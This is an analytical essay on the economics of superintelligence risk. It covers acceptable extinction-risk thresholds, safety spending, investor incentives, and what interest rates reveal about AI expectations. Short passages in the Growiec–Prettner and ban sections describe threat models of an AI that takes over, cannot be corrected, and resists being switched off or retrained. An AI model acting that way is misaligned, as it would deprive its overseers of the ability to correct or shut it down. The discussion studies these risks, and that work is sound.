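where p′ and x′ are what that dollar adds to p and x. The second term can make the next dollar harmful even when the project as a whole is worth having. Take a gain of $100 trillion, a loss of $900 trillion, a 5% risk and a 50% chance of success, all invented. The project is worth $25 trillion on average. If another billion dollars raises the chance of success by 0.0005 percentage points, it adds $250 million. But if it also raises the risk by 0.0001 percentage points, it costs $500 million, so society would be worse off even if the billion were free.

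G and L matter as much as x, though most public argument is about x. If extinction were an infinite loss, no finite gain could justify any risk of it, so economists who study the question put a finite value on lives.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society has to decide how long to run it. Jones values a year of an average American's life at $250,000, about six times what that person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year therefore gains 10% of consumption but has a 1% chance of losing something worth six times consumption, which is an average loss of 6%. The gain is larger, so society should run it.

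This stops being true as people get richer, because another dollar matters less to them and another year of life is worth more dollars. Society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the 10% gain. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. Economists measure this with γ, which is 1 for someone who values every doubling of consumption equally (logarithmic utility) and higher for someone to whom extra consumption loses value faster.

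With γ at 1, society should stop after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is one in three. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%. With γ at 3, it should stop after less than two and a half years.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss in the first year is 12% of consumption, which is more than the gain. Society should then never switch the AI on, even with γ at 1. Whether society should run the AI for forty years or not at all therefore depends on whether the risk is 1% or 2%. Jones made up both figures, and nobody could now measure the real risk accurately enough to tell them apart.

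In a second model, the whole risk comes at once when society adopts the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite consumption is hardly better than 10% growth. With γ at 2, a year of life in the model is worth 6 at today's consumption and 7 at infinite consumption. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually provide much of that improvement. A society that already lives well would be risking nearly everything it has for a small gain.

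Longer lives change the answer much more. If the AI also halved the yearly death rate, from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy would rise from 100 to 200 years, and the acceptable risk with γ at 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29%. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. A lower death rate also directly offsets the risk of extinction, because the model counts only the total risk of death, whether from cancer or from AI.

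That assumption is questionable because it implies that a 10% chance of human extinction is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would think the chance of extinction far worse, because nobody would be left to carry on, and Jones acknowledges that this view could lower the acceptable risk.

### A model that accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use similar mathematics and reach a far stricter answer. In their model, AI takes over the world's important decisions and growth rises to 30% a year. With a discount rate of 3% and γ at 1.5, a risk of immediate extinction is acceptable only if it is below 0.28%. That threshold is 45% with γ at 1 and about 0.001% with γ at 2.

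Growiec and Prettner's limit is strict mostly because their formula values life so highly. At a γ of 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. On Jones's figures for American consumption, that would be about $17 million a year, while American government agencies use about $10 million for a whole life. Using Jones's value in their calculation, with everything else unchanged, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Assumptions about the technology matter much less. Raising growth under AI from 10% to 40% a year moves their limit only from 0.18% to 0.30%.

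Their treatment of delayed catastrophes is more useful. A system might pursue human interests at first and do harm later, when circumstances change and it won't let anyone correct its goals. They write the chance of doom as

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

where p₁ is the chance that such an AI arrives, p₂ that it then takes over, p₃ that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ that its goals are right at first but it cannot be corrected. If each is 50%, the total is 19%, and a third of that comes from systems that seemed safe when they took over. Passing every test before launch would not remove this part of the risk.

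In Growiec and Prettner's model, a delay makes a catastrophe more tolerable because discounting shrinks distant losses. Even certain extinction would be acceptable in exchange for fast growth if it came at least 196 years after the takeover, although the people alive by then might disagree.

### Bostrom's case for accepting a high risk

Bostrom (2026) bases his whole argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on longer lives, which Growiec and Prettner leave out of their main results. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day and everyone alive will die eventually if nothing changes.

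Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If a superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, people would die only at the rate that such 20-year-olds do now, and life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it therefore increases the average person's expected years of life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. This is the break-even condition again, with a loss of 40 years and a gain of 1,360.

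The result depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If medicine improved but ageing continued, so that life expectancy rose only to 60 years, the acceptable risk would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be 67%.

Discounting also lowers the payoff. If people value each year of life 3% less than the year before, 1,400 years are worth only about 1.4 times as much as 40, because most of the extra years are so far away.

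| Life expectancy if the launch succeeds | Acceptable risk without discounting | Acceptable risk with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 44% |
| 60 years | 33% | 15% |

Jones's model gives a similar acceptable risk, about 50%, if we use Bostrom's lifespan of 1,400 years and set γ to 2. So the two economists' models and Bostrom's differ less in method than in their assumptions about what superintelligence would do for health and how much a year of life is worth.

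Bostrom concludes that when a company should launch depends on the risk and on how fast safety work reduces it. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people continue to die of other causes in the meantime. If safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch in his basic model is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. That takes eight months from a starting risk of 20%, and more than nine years from 50%. If safety work halves the risk every year, it is better to wait until the risk is down to about 3%. If safety work achieves nothing, it is best in this model to launch immediately, even at a 95% risk.

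In the tables of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 3% discounting lengthens the recommended wait from eight months to 2.6 years when the starting risk is 20%. When the risk is 50% and there is no safety progress, discounting changes the advice from launching immediately to never launching. But discounting can also favor an earlier launch if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, because impatient people would want it sooner.

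Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once the system exists, because researchers can then test it and use it to help them. He therefore favours moving quickly until a system is ready, then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely. That would support spending on capabilities now. But the pause would come when investors have spent the most and have the most to gain from going ahead, so whoever funds development needs some assurance that the pause will happen.

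### Future generations, consent and unequal benefits

Bostrom counts only people who are alive today, and the choice of whom to count can reverse the answer. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström finds this restriction startling because Bostrom's earlier work as a philosopher helped make the welfare of distant generations a central reason for preventing extinction.

Suppose that for each person alive today, 100 more will live in the future if humanity survives, and that superintelligence would give everyone 1,400 years of life instead of 80. If the alternative to launching now is never launching, the acceptable risk is still 94%, because future people would gain as much as people alive today. But if the alternative is a safe launch after everyone now alive has died, the acceptable risk falls to about 1%. Future people would get their 1,400 years even if the launch were delayed,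 but a catastrophe now would mean they never live. Future generations are therefore a strong reason to wait, provided that waiting makes the launch safer and doesn't become permanent.

Jones finds a similar split. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI does. His model doesn't include the option of waiting for a safer system.

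The acceptable risk also differs among people alive today. On Bostrom's figures, with 3% discounting, someone who expects to live another ten years should accept a risk of up to 76%, while someone who expects another seventy should accept no more than 31%. Bostrom agrees that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour an earlier launch.

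This assumes that the worst off would get the treatment. If only 1% of people did, the average life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 54 years, and the acceptable risk without discounting would be 25%. But 54 years is only an average, and the other 99% would be risking their lives for no extra years. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country and people involved in the launch might benefit more than others. He leaves the issue outside his paper, but a charitable funder that works with poor families has to consider it.

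Häggström also objects that nobody has asked the people whose lives are at stake. People can't opt out of a superintelligence the way a patient can refuse an operation. He thinks that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years.

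A defender could say that such people haven't thought about how soon they will die anyway. If that is true of some, it is a reason to explain the choice to them before asking, but not to make it for them. Bostrom himself observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once.

Bostrom acknowledges much of this. He writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, since nobody controls the date of superintelligence and attempts to change it have other effects. In the forum version, he adds that he had planned a second analysis, covering future generations, which may never appear. Häggström is unimpressed because he thinks researchers are responsible for which half of an argument they publish first, especially when the people running AI companies may act on it.

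### The case for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current knowledge, and that nobody should take the risk. According to Bostrom's summary, their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure it needs and research into better algorithms.

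One of the main arguments for expecting a negative payoff is that developers would get only one attempt at giving a superintelligence the right goals. Engineers usually learn from failures, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals that had taken control would not let anyone switch it off or retrain it. Growiec and Prettner accept this argument and add that almost any goal gives a system reasons to protect itself and gather resources.

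Dario Amodei disagrees. In a passage Häggström quotes, Amodei says that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat theoretical stories about those systems turn out to be wrong. Häggström replies that if Amodei's experience gives him grounds to expect a better outcome, he should explain those grounds. This is a fair demand, because experience with systems that people can still correct may provide little evidence about one that they can't.

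Refusing to launch superintelligence now can make sense even if Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong that doom is nearly certain. At a 99% risk, launching would reduce the average person's expected remaining life from 40 years to 14, so it fails even Bostrom's undiscounted calculation. With 3% discounting, it fails at any risk above 44%.

They also seem to want superintelligence, but only after a very long delay, and suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could help humanity build it safely. So part of their dispute with Bostrom is about how long to wait. If the risk starts at 99% and safety work lowers it by 1% a year, the best wait in his own model is 35 years, or 97 with discounting. The rest is mostly about how dangerous the first system would be and how quickly research could make it safer.

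### Paying to lower the risk

If the risk is too high, a society can also spend money to reduce it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes it for granted that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much of its income society should spend on making it safer. If s is that share, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

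Effectiveness here is an elasticity, as in the formula for splitting a budget between safety and capability. Jones deliberately starts with low numbers, assuming that 1% more spending reduces the risk by only 0.01% of its current level and that the risk of extinction is 1%. He values a remaining life at $10 million, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying 0.01, 1% and 180 gives 1.8%, so society should spend about 1.8% of its output on reducing the risk, which is more than $500 billion a year for the United States.

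Jones's full model lets the effectiveness of spending change as the budget grows. Its main case assumes that spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's output would achieve half of that reduction. Even so, the best budget is 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. In this case, Jones places no value on future generations. If he counts one future generation as large as the present one, the best budget is nearly 30%.

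Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He admits nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. His figure for the effectiveness of spending is a bigger weakness, because it is a guess. If spending were only a fifth as effective as he assumes, the best budget would be zero. He also ran ten million simulations with different values for the uncertain numbers. The best budget averaged 8.1% of output but was zero in a third of them.

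Safety spending can therefore be worthwhile even when capability spending is not. Suppose the extinction risk is 7% and society should accept at most 4.9%, the limit in Jones's earlier model when γ is 2 and AI does not lengthen lives. More capability spending would then do harm. In the main case of his later model, safety spending cuts the risk by a third. The same proportional cut would lower 7% to 4.7%, just low enough to make building superintelligence worthwhile, before counting the cost of the safety work.

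### Why private investors may fund it anyway

Shareholders can't lose more than they invest. Suppose a company spends $1 trillion on a system that, if it works, will earn the company $5 trillion and bring the American public $100 trillion in benefits. The catastrophe would kill everyone. If each of 340 million American lives is valued at $10 million, the loss to Americans alone would be $3,400 trillion.

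| Risk of catastrophe | Company's expected revenue on $1 trillion | Expected value to the American public |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4.95 trillion | +$65 trillion |
| 3% | $4.85 trillion | −$5 trillion |
| 10% | $4.5 trillion | −$250 trillion |
| 50% | $2.5 trillion | −$1,650 trillion |

The public should refuse once the risk passes about 2.9%. The company expects a profit at any risk below 80%.

Investors would die in the catastrophe too, but each of them bears only a tiny part of the harm. Suppose an investor puts in $1 billion and thereby raises the chance of extinction by one in a million. If a life is valued at $10 million, the investor's own expected loss is $10, while the expected loss to all Americans is $3.4 billion. An investor who carefully considered personal safety would therefore still find the investment attractive.

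Liability law is little help, because a court can't take more from a company than the company owns, and after an extinction there would be no courts. Jones calls the harm that AI laboratories may impose on others a huge externality. He asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. Such a tax would charge investors before any harm occurred, while they could still be made to pay.

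The people making the decisions may also tolerate more risk than most. SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, quotes Jones as saying that risk-tolerant AI entrepreneurs "may be more willing to take these gambles" than the average person. Growiec and Prettner make the same point about political leaders and the heads of AI companies. They report that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the danger at around 10–25% while continuing to build AI.

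Competition adds to the pressure. Suppose a company's rivals are already running a 10% risk of catastrophe. Joining them would raise the risk to 11% and give the company a one-in-five chance of a $10 trillion prize. Its expected winnings would be about $1.8 trillion, while the extra percentage point of risk would cost Americans $34 trillion. If the company stayed out, it would still face the 10% risk, with no chance of the prize. Each rival can reason the same way, so they may all join a race that they would all prefer nobody ran.

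### Whether one investor's refusal matters

An investor can reply that refusing to invest would change almost nothing. If a pension saver sells AI shares, the company has as much money as before. When a company issues new shares, other investors may buy them instead. In 2026, a shortage of chips also limited some projects more than a shortage of money did. In the example above, each dollar invested did $3.40 of expected harm. If other investors would replace 95 cents of every dollar withheld, refusing to invest a dollar prevents only 17 cents of expected harm.

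This is a good argument for a small investor, but it also weakens the dominance claim. If withholding a dollar hardly delays superintelligence, then investing one hardly speeds it up. The investor may still buy the shares for the financial return, but can no longer say that the purchase helps to cure disease. A charitable funder, which wants cures rather than returns, loses its main reason to invest in capability.

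The reply also becomes less convincing as the investor gets bigger. A government or a very large fund may be able to change what a company does, and other investors may copy its decision. If thousands of small investors each invest because one refusal would be too small to matter, together they finance the project.

A leading company faces a similar problem. Bostrom thinks it would do relatively little harm by using its lead to pause for safety, but the pause would end when a rival caught up, and he judges the current lead to be only a few months. A government could hold back every company in its territory for longer, but the work might then move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, and a temporary ban might become permanent.

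Bostrom does think a limited agreement is possible if American and Chinese projects are about equally advanced when dangerous systems are close. Both countries could stop their large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

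## What an extra dollar is worth in each future

If a superintelligence killed everyone, a shareholder's gains would be worthless. If it made everyone rich, the gains would matter little, because shareholders could already afford nearly anything. But if it took away people's jobs and gave them nothing in return, a few thousand dollars from AI shares could keep a family in its home. The value of an investment therefore depends on which future it pays off in, as well as how much it pays.

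### Weighting payoffs by need

Jones's γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, also shows how much a dollar is worth in each future. If someone's consumption becomes x times what it is today, an extra dollar is worth

x^(−γ)

times as much to them as a dollar today. With γ at 4, which is strong risk aversion, a dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much if consumption falls by a quarter, and one ten-thousandth as much if it rises tenfold. After extinction it is worth nothing.

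These weights can reverse the earlier comparison between superintelligence and a power plant. The table uses the probabilities and returns from that invented example, with a payoff of either $20 or $5 if superintelligence works and pays investors. It multiplies each return by its probability and by the value of a dollar in that future, with γ = 4.

| Investor's consumption if superintelligence works | Superintelligence, $20 payoff | Superintelligence, $5 payoff | Power plant |
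|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored, so every dollar counts equally | $4.25 | $1.25 | $1.80 |
| Falls by a quarter if AI investors are paid, rises tenfold if they are not | $12.89 | $3.41 | $2.26 |
| Rises tenfold either way | $0.25 | $0.25 | $1.00 |

The second row describes a worker who loses out when AI companies keep the gains and becomes rich when everyone shares them. This worker is better off with the investment with the $5 payoff than with the power plant, even though its average return is lower, because the money comes when the worker needs it most. People insure their houses for the same reason, even though insurers pay out less on average than they charge. In the third row everyone becomes rich, and the power plant is better than even the investment with the $20 payoff, because it pays more in the one future where money still matters.

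The insurance argument supports only a limited stake, because each dollar of winnings makes the next one less valuable. With the $5 payoff, the worker should stop buying once the winnings would bring consumption back to about 95% of today's level. For someone who spends $40,000 a year and would otherwise drop to $30,000, that means winnings of about $7,800 a year. Even with the $20 payoff, the worker should stop once the winnings would bring consumption to about one and a half times today's level. The Kelly rule also limited the stake, but it did not account for what else might happen to the investor when the bet paid off.

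Someone who expects shared abundance or extinction has a reason to spend more now instead of investing. With γ at 4, even a thousandfold return would be worth only ten cents per dollar invested to a person whose consumption had risen tenfold. But the case for spending now is weaker if the person is unsure which future will come. Suppose someone has $100 to divide between now and later, earns no interest and has no other income. With γ still at 4 and a 50% chance that money will be useless later, the best plan is to spend $54 now, only $4 more than if money were certain to keep its value. At a 90% chance, the best plan is to spend $64. A risk-averse person still saves a lot because running out of money would be so bad in the futures where it keeps its value. With γ at 1, the person would spend $67 at a 50% chance.

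A charitable funder should weight each future by what an extra dollar would be worth to the people it helps. If those people would share in the abundance, the funder should give now, while its money can still do them good. If they would be left out, AI shares could provide money for them as their need grows. A government can insure people by taxing those who gain and paying those who lose, so it doesn't need to own AI shares for this purpose.

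### How much investors might pay for the insurance

If many people want this insurance, they will bid up the price of AI shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models how far the price would rise. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, gave AI agents an outline and a list of requirements. The agents wrote most of the paper and tested it against the list. Chen wrote the preface and most of one appendix, and corrected a few errors by hand.

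In the model, a typical household buys shares on the stock market, while a separate group of AI owners holds private stakes that the household can't buy. Some are founders' shares, and others are stakes in companies that don't exist yet. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity. When one occurs, total consumption rises by 50%, but the household's share halves, so the household consumes a quarter less. AI companies' dividends rise 3.2-fold, while other companies' dividends rise by only 20%. Public AI shares therefore partly protect the household against its loss.

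The price-dividend ratio, which is a share's price divided by its yearly dividend, is A/(1 − A), where

A = 0.905 × [(1 − p) + p(1 − ξ) × 3.16 × d]

p is the yearly chance of a singularity, ξ is the chance that a singularity causes extinction, and d is the factor by which dividends jump. 3.16 is the value of a dollar after consumption has fallen by a quarter, and 0.905 reflects the household's impatience and 2% growth in ordinary years. For non-AI shares, d is 1.2, so a 1% yearly chance of a singularity with no extinction risk gives a ratio of 13.3. The formula is less accurate for AI shares, because their dividend jumps shrink as these shares come to dominate the market. Chen calculates the figures for AI shares step by step to allow for this.

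| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | Ratio for AI shares | Ratio for other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

A 1% yearly chance of a singularity makes AI shares about twice as expensive as other shares, relative to dividends. Extinction risk narrows the gap, because nobody benefits from a dividend after extinction. Households accept lower returns on AI shares in exchange for protection against a singularity. When AI shares are priced at 26.5 times their dividends, they return about 6% in a year without a singularity, while other shares return nearly 10%.

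So a high price for AI shares need not mean that investors expect high profits. Some buyers may be afraid of losing their jobs. But Chen's evidence for this is thin. The technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015, but faster earnings growth alone could explain that. The model's results also depend on an assumed 25% fall in consumption, which nobody can check in advance.

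The paper also contains mistakes. According to Proposition 3, risk-averse households may block AI development that would benefit society overall, because they can't insure against losing out. Chen writes in the preface that the proposition is incorrect as written, and that his instructions should have told the agents to leave extinction risk out of that part. The proposition holds without that risk. The agents also describe an extreme singularity in which total consumption rises tenfold and the household's own consumption halves. They value a dollar in that future at 160,000 times its present worth, but with γ at 4 the correct figure is 16. The error doesn't change their conclusion, because even at 16 the model gives AI shares an infinite price.

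A tax could remove most of the need for such insurance. In the same extreme case, suppose the government took 30% of the AI owners' consumption, wasted more than a quarter of what it took and gave the rest to the household. The household would then consume 3.5 times as much as before the singularity. Anyone who expects governments to do this has much less reason to hold AI shares as protection, and would lose money on them if other buyers started to expect it too.

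### A race to save

Buying protection may also be useless if everyone does it. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, imagines a future in which AI replaces all human labour and households receive shares of the AI labour according to their wealth. In the main case, a household that is 10% richer than average gets 10% more AI labour than average, so each household has a reason to save more than its neighbours before then.

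In the model, the total amount of AI labour is fixed and all households start with the same wealth. They all save more, but each still ends up with an equal share, so they have given up consumption without gaining an advantage. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a result that is worse for all.

The race also raises interest rates. Only physical capital, such as factories, counts towards a household's share of AI labour. A household that lends its money instead of buying capital gets a smaller share, so lenders demand a high rate to compensate. Maresca ran the model with two sets of forecasts for when AI would arrive, one from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from Metaculus, a forecasting site.

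| Forecasts | One-year rate without the race | One-year rate with the race | Thirty-year rate without the race | Thirty-year rate with the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 3.1% | 9.9% | 7.2% | 12.2% |
| Metaculus | 3.1% | 16.3% | 5.7% | 12.5% |

Households in the model save around 80% of output at first, which Maresca admits is extreme. Without the race, they would consume more than they produced for the first 5 to 12 years, because they would expect to be rich later. Real households probably wouldn't do either. Many people don't expect AI to replace them, and people who spend most of their income on rent couldn't save 80% of it.

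The extra saving is wasteful because the supply of AI labour is assumed to be fixed. In reality, savings can pay for more chips, which can run more AI workers. Part of the saving would then add to total output, and the rest would go into the contest over who owns that output. A worker who fears being left with nothing may still be wise to save more, but a society that wanted to protect its workers could do so more cheaply by agreeing in advance to share the gains.

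### What interest rates ought to show

If investors expected money to lose its value soon, they should already be acting on it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that this should raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People have little reason to save if they expect to be rich later or to be dead. In both cases lenders become scarce and borrowers have to offer higher rates.

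A standard formula for the real rate combines the two effects:

r = ρ + γg + x

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption and x is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30% a year, the benchmark Chow et al. use for transformative AI, gives 31%. If growth stayed at 2% but the yearly chance of extinction were 10%, the rate would be 13%.

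Share prices are harder to interpret. Fast growth may raise profits, but it also raises interest rates, which makes future profits worth less today. Extinction risk lowers share prices, so if investors expected both, prices could rise or fall.

In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates have tended to come before higher growth. Inflation forecasts from 89 countries, used to calculate real rates where no inflation-linked bonds existed, gave similar results. None of these countries expected growth close to 30%, so applying the pattern to superintelligence relies on the theory.

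The argument gives a rough prediction of interest rates even though the date of superintelligence is uncertain. If each year brings a chance h of an event that makes money nearly worthless, through abundance or extinction, lenders should ask for about h on top of the usual rate. If the usual real rate is 2%, the invented sceptic, who put h at 2%, would expect a ten-year real rate of about 4%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation would imply 7%, and Kokotajlo's forecast about 35%.

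The actual rate was 2.91% on 13 November 2026, according to Federal Reserve figures in the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026). That allows an h of about 0.9%, or roughly a 9% chance over ten years. If lenders would otherwise have accepted a zero real return, it would allow a 25% chance over the same period. On this reading, bond yields imply a much lower chance than most of the forecasters give.

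But those forecasts are about AI that can do the work of human experts, and abundance could come much later. If factories, power supplies and clinical trials held growth to 5% a year after superintelligence arrived, interest rates would show little sign of it. Basil Halperin similarly thinks, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), that rates can show that investors don't expect 30% growth soon, but that an expectation of 5% would be hard to detect. Kokotajlo could therefore be right about the date without bonds being mispriced.

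### Why rates have risen

Rates have moved in the direction the theory predicts. When Halperin spoke in March, the thirty-year real rate was 2.75%, which he called the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms. By August it had passed 3%, according to 金融界's *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率，全球经济与股市繁荣面临“资本稀缺”考验* (2026).

However, Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, attributes the rise to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold twice as many bonds by mid-August as in all of 2025. This borrowing shows that the companies expect AI to be profitable, as Wachter and Wachter also inferred from the companies' spending, but it doesn't show that households expect to become rich or die.

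Robin Brooks, an economist at the Brookings Institution, blames the rise in long-term rates on the American government's debt instead. In Collection Industry News' *The market bloodbath just exposed Wall Street’s true fears about U.S. debt*, he argues that if AI had been pushing up those rates, the rate investors expected for the decade starting in 2036 should have fallen when AI shares fell sharply in November, and it didn't. One selloff is weak evidence, since other news arrived at the same time. *US-Anleihen* gives a third cause for the mid-November rise, that investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its own rate in December.

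*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) tries to isolate the effect of AI by examining interest rates around 30 model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Rates fell after the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors saw each release as bringing explosive growth or extinction closer.

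Rates fell mostly around the 17 releases when Metaculus forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier, and changed little around the other 13. This pattern is unlikely to be chance over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, but the evidence is weaker over 30 days.

In a simple model with γ at 2, the average release lowered either investors' expected growth by 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.1 points. The model can't show whether that outcome is good or bad. In the earlier version of the paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi call these outcomes "bliss" and "doom" and show that they affect asset prices in the same way, because money is useless after either.

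Fear of losing wages explains falling interest rates better than expectations of slower growth do, since it seems odd that faster progress in AI would make investors expect slower growth. In a second paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Maresca finds that AI could raise growth from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Maresca explains in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* that workers who expect to lose their wages and can't buy shares put their savings into safe assets. With so many people wanting to lend, borrowers can offer very little interest. Maresca considers this result and the earlier one of 10–16% to be the two ends of the range that theory allows.

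Andrews and Farboodi also cite a study by Björkegren in which rates fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones. That would fit this explanation, since people may expect to share more of the gains from a model that anyone can run. But Andrews and Farboodi list other possible causes, such as rich households saving most of what they gain from AI, or AI improving the government's finances and making its bonds safer.

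### Whether markets are a good guide

Investors may also expect money to keep its value after superintelligence. The essay *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* argues that new goods could give even rich people something worth saving for, such as a treatment that added fifty healthy years to life. If such treatments were scarce and expensive, a dollar could be worth more after superintelligence than before, and people who expected it would save more. One commenter replied that most investors would still expect extra money to matter less to them once they were much richer, so low rates remain some evidence that they don't expect AGI soon. The reply seems right if the new goods are cheap, as the argument for shared abundance assumes.

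Markets can also be wrong. In the forum post that became their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that the low interest rates of the time meant either that transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or that investors were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) took the first view and counted low rates as evidence for its forecast. Most investors, though, have probably never considered how superintelligence would change the value of a thirty-year bond. In a February 2026 poll of economists reported in Robeco's *Divergent* (2026), nearly 60% thought AI would have a negligible effect on the neutral real rate, the rate that neither speeds up the economy nor slows it down.

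Someone who is sure that the market is wrong can bet that bond prices will fall, but the bet pays off only if other investors change their minds while money is still useful. A person who expects abundance or extinction within a few years could instead borrow at today's rates and spend the money. But if neither comes, the borrower will still owe the debt and may have to repay it from lower wages.
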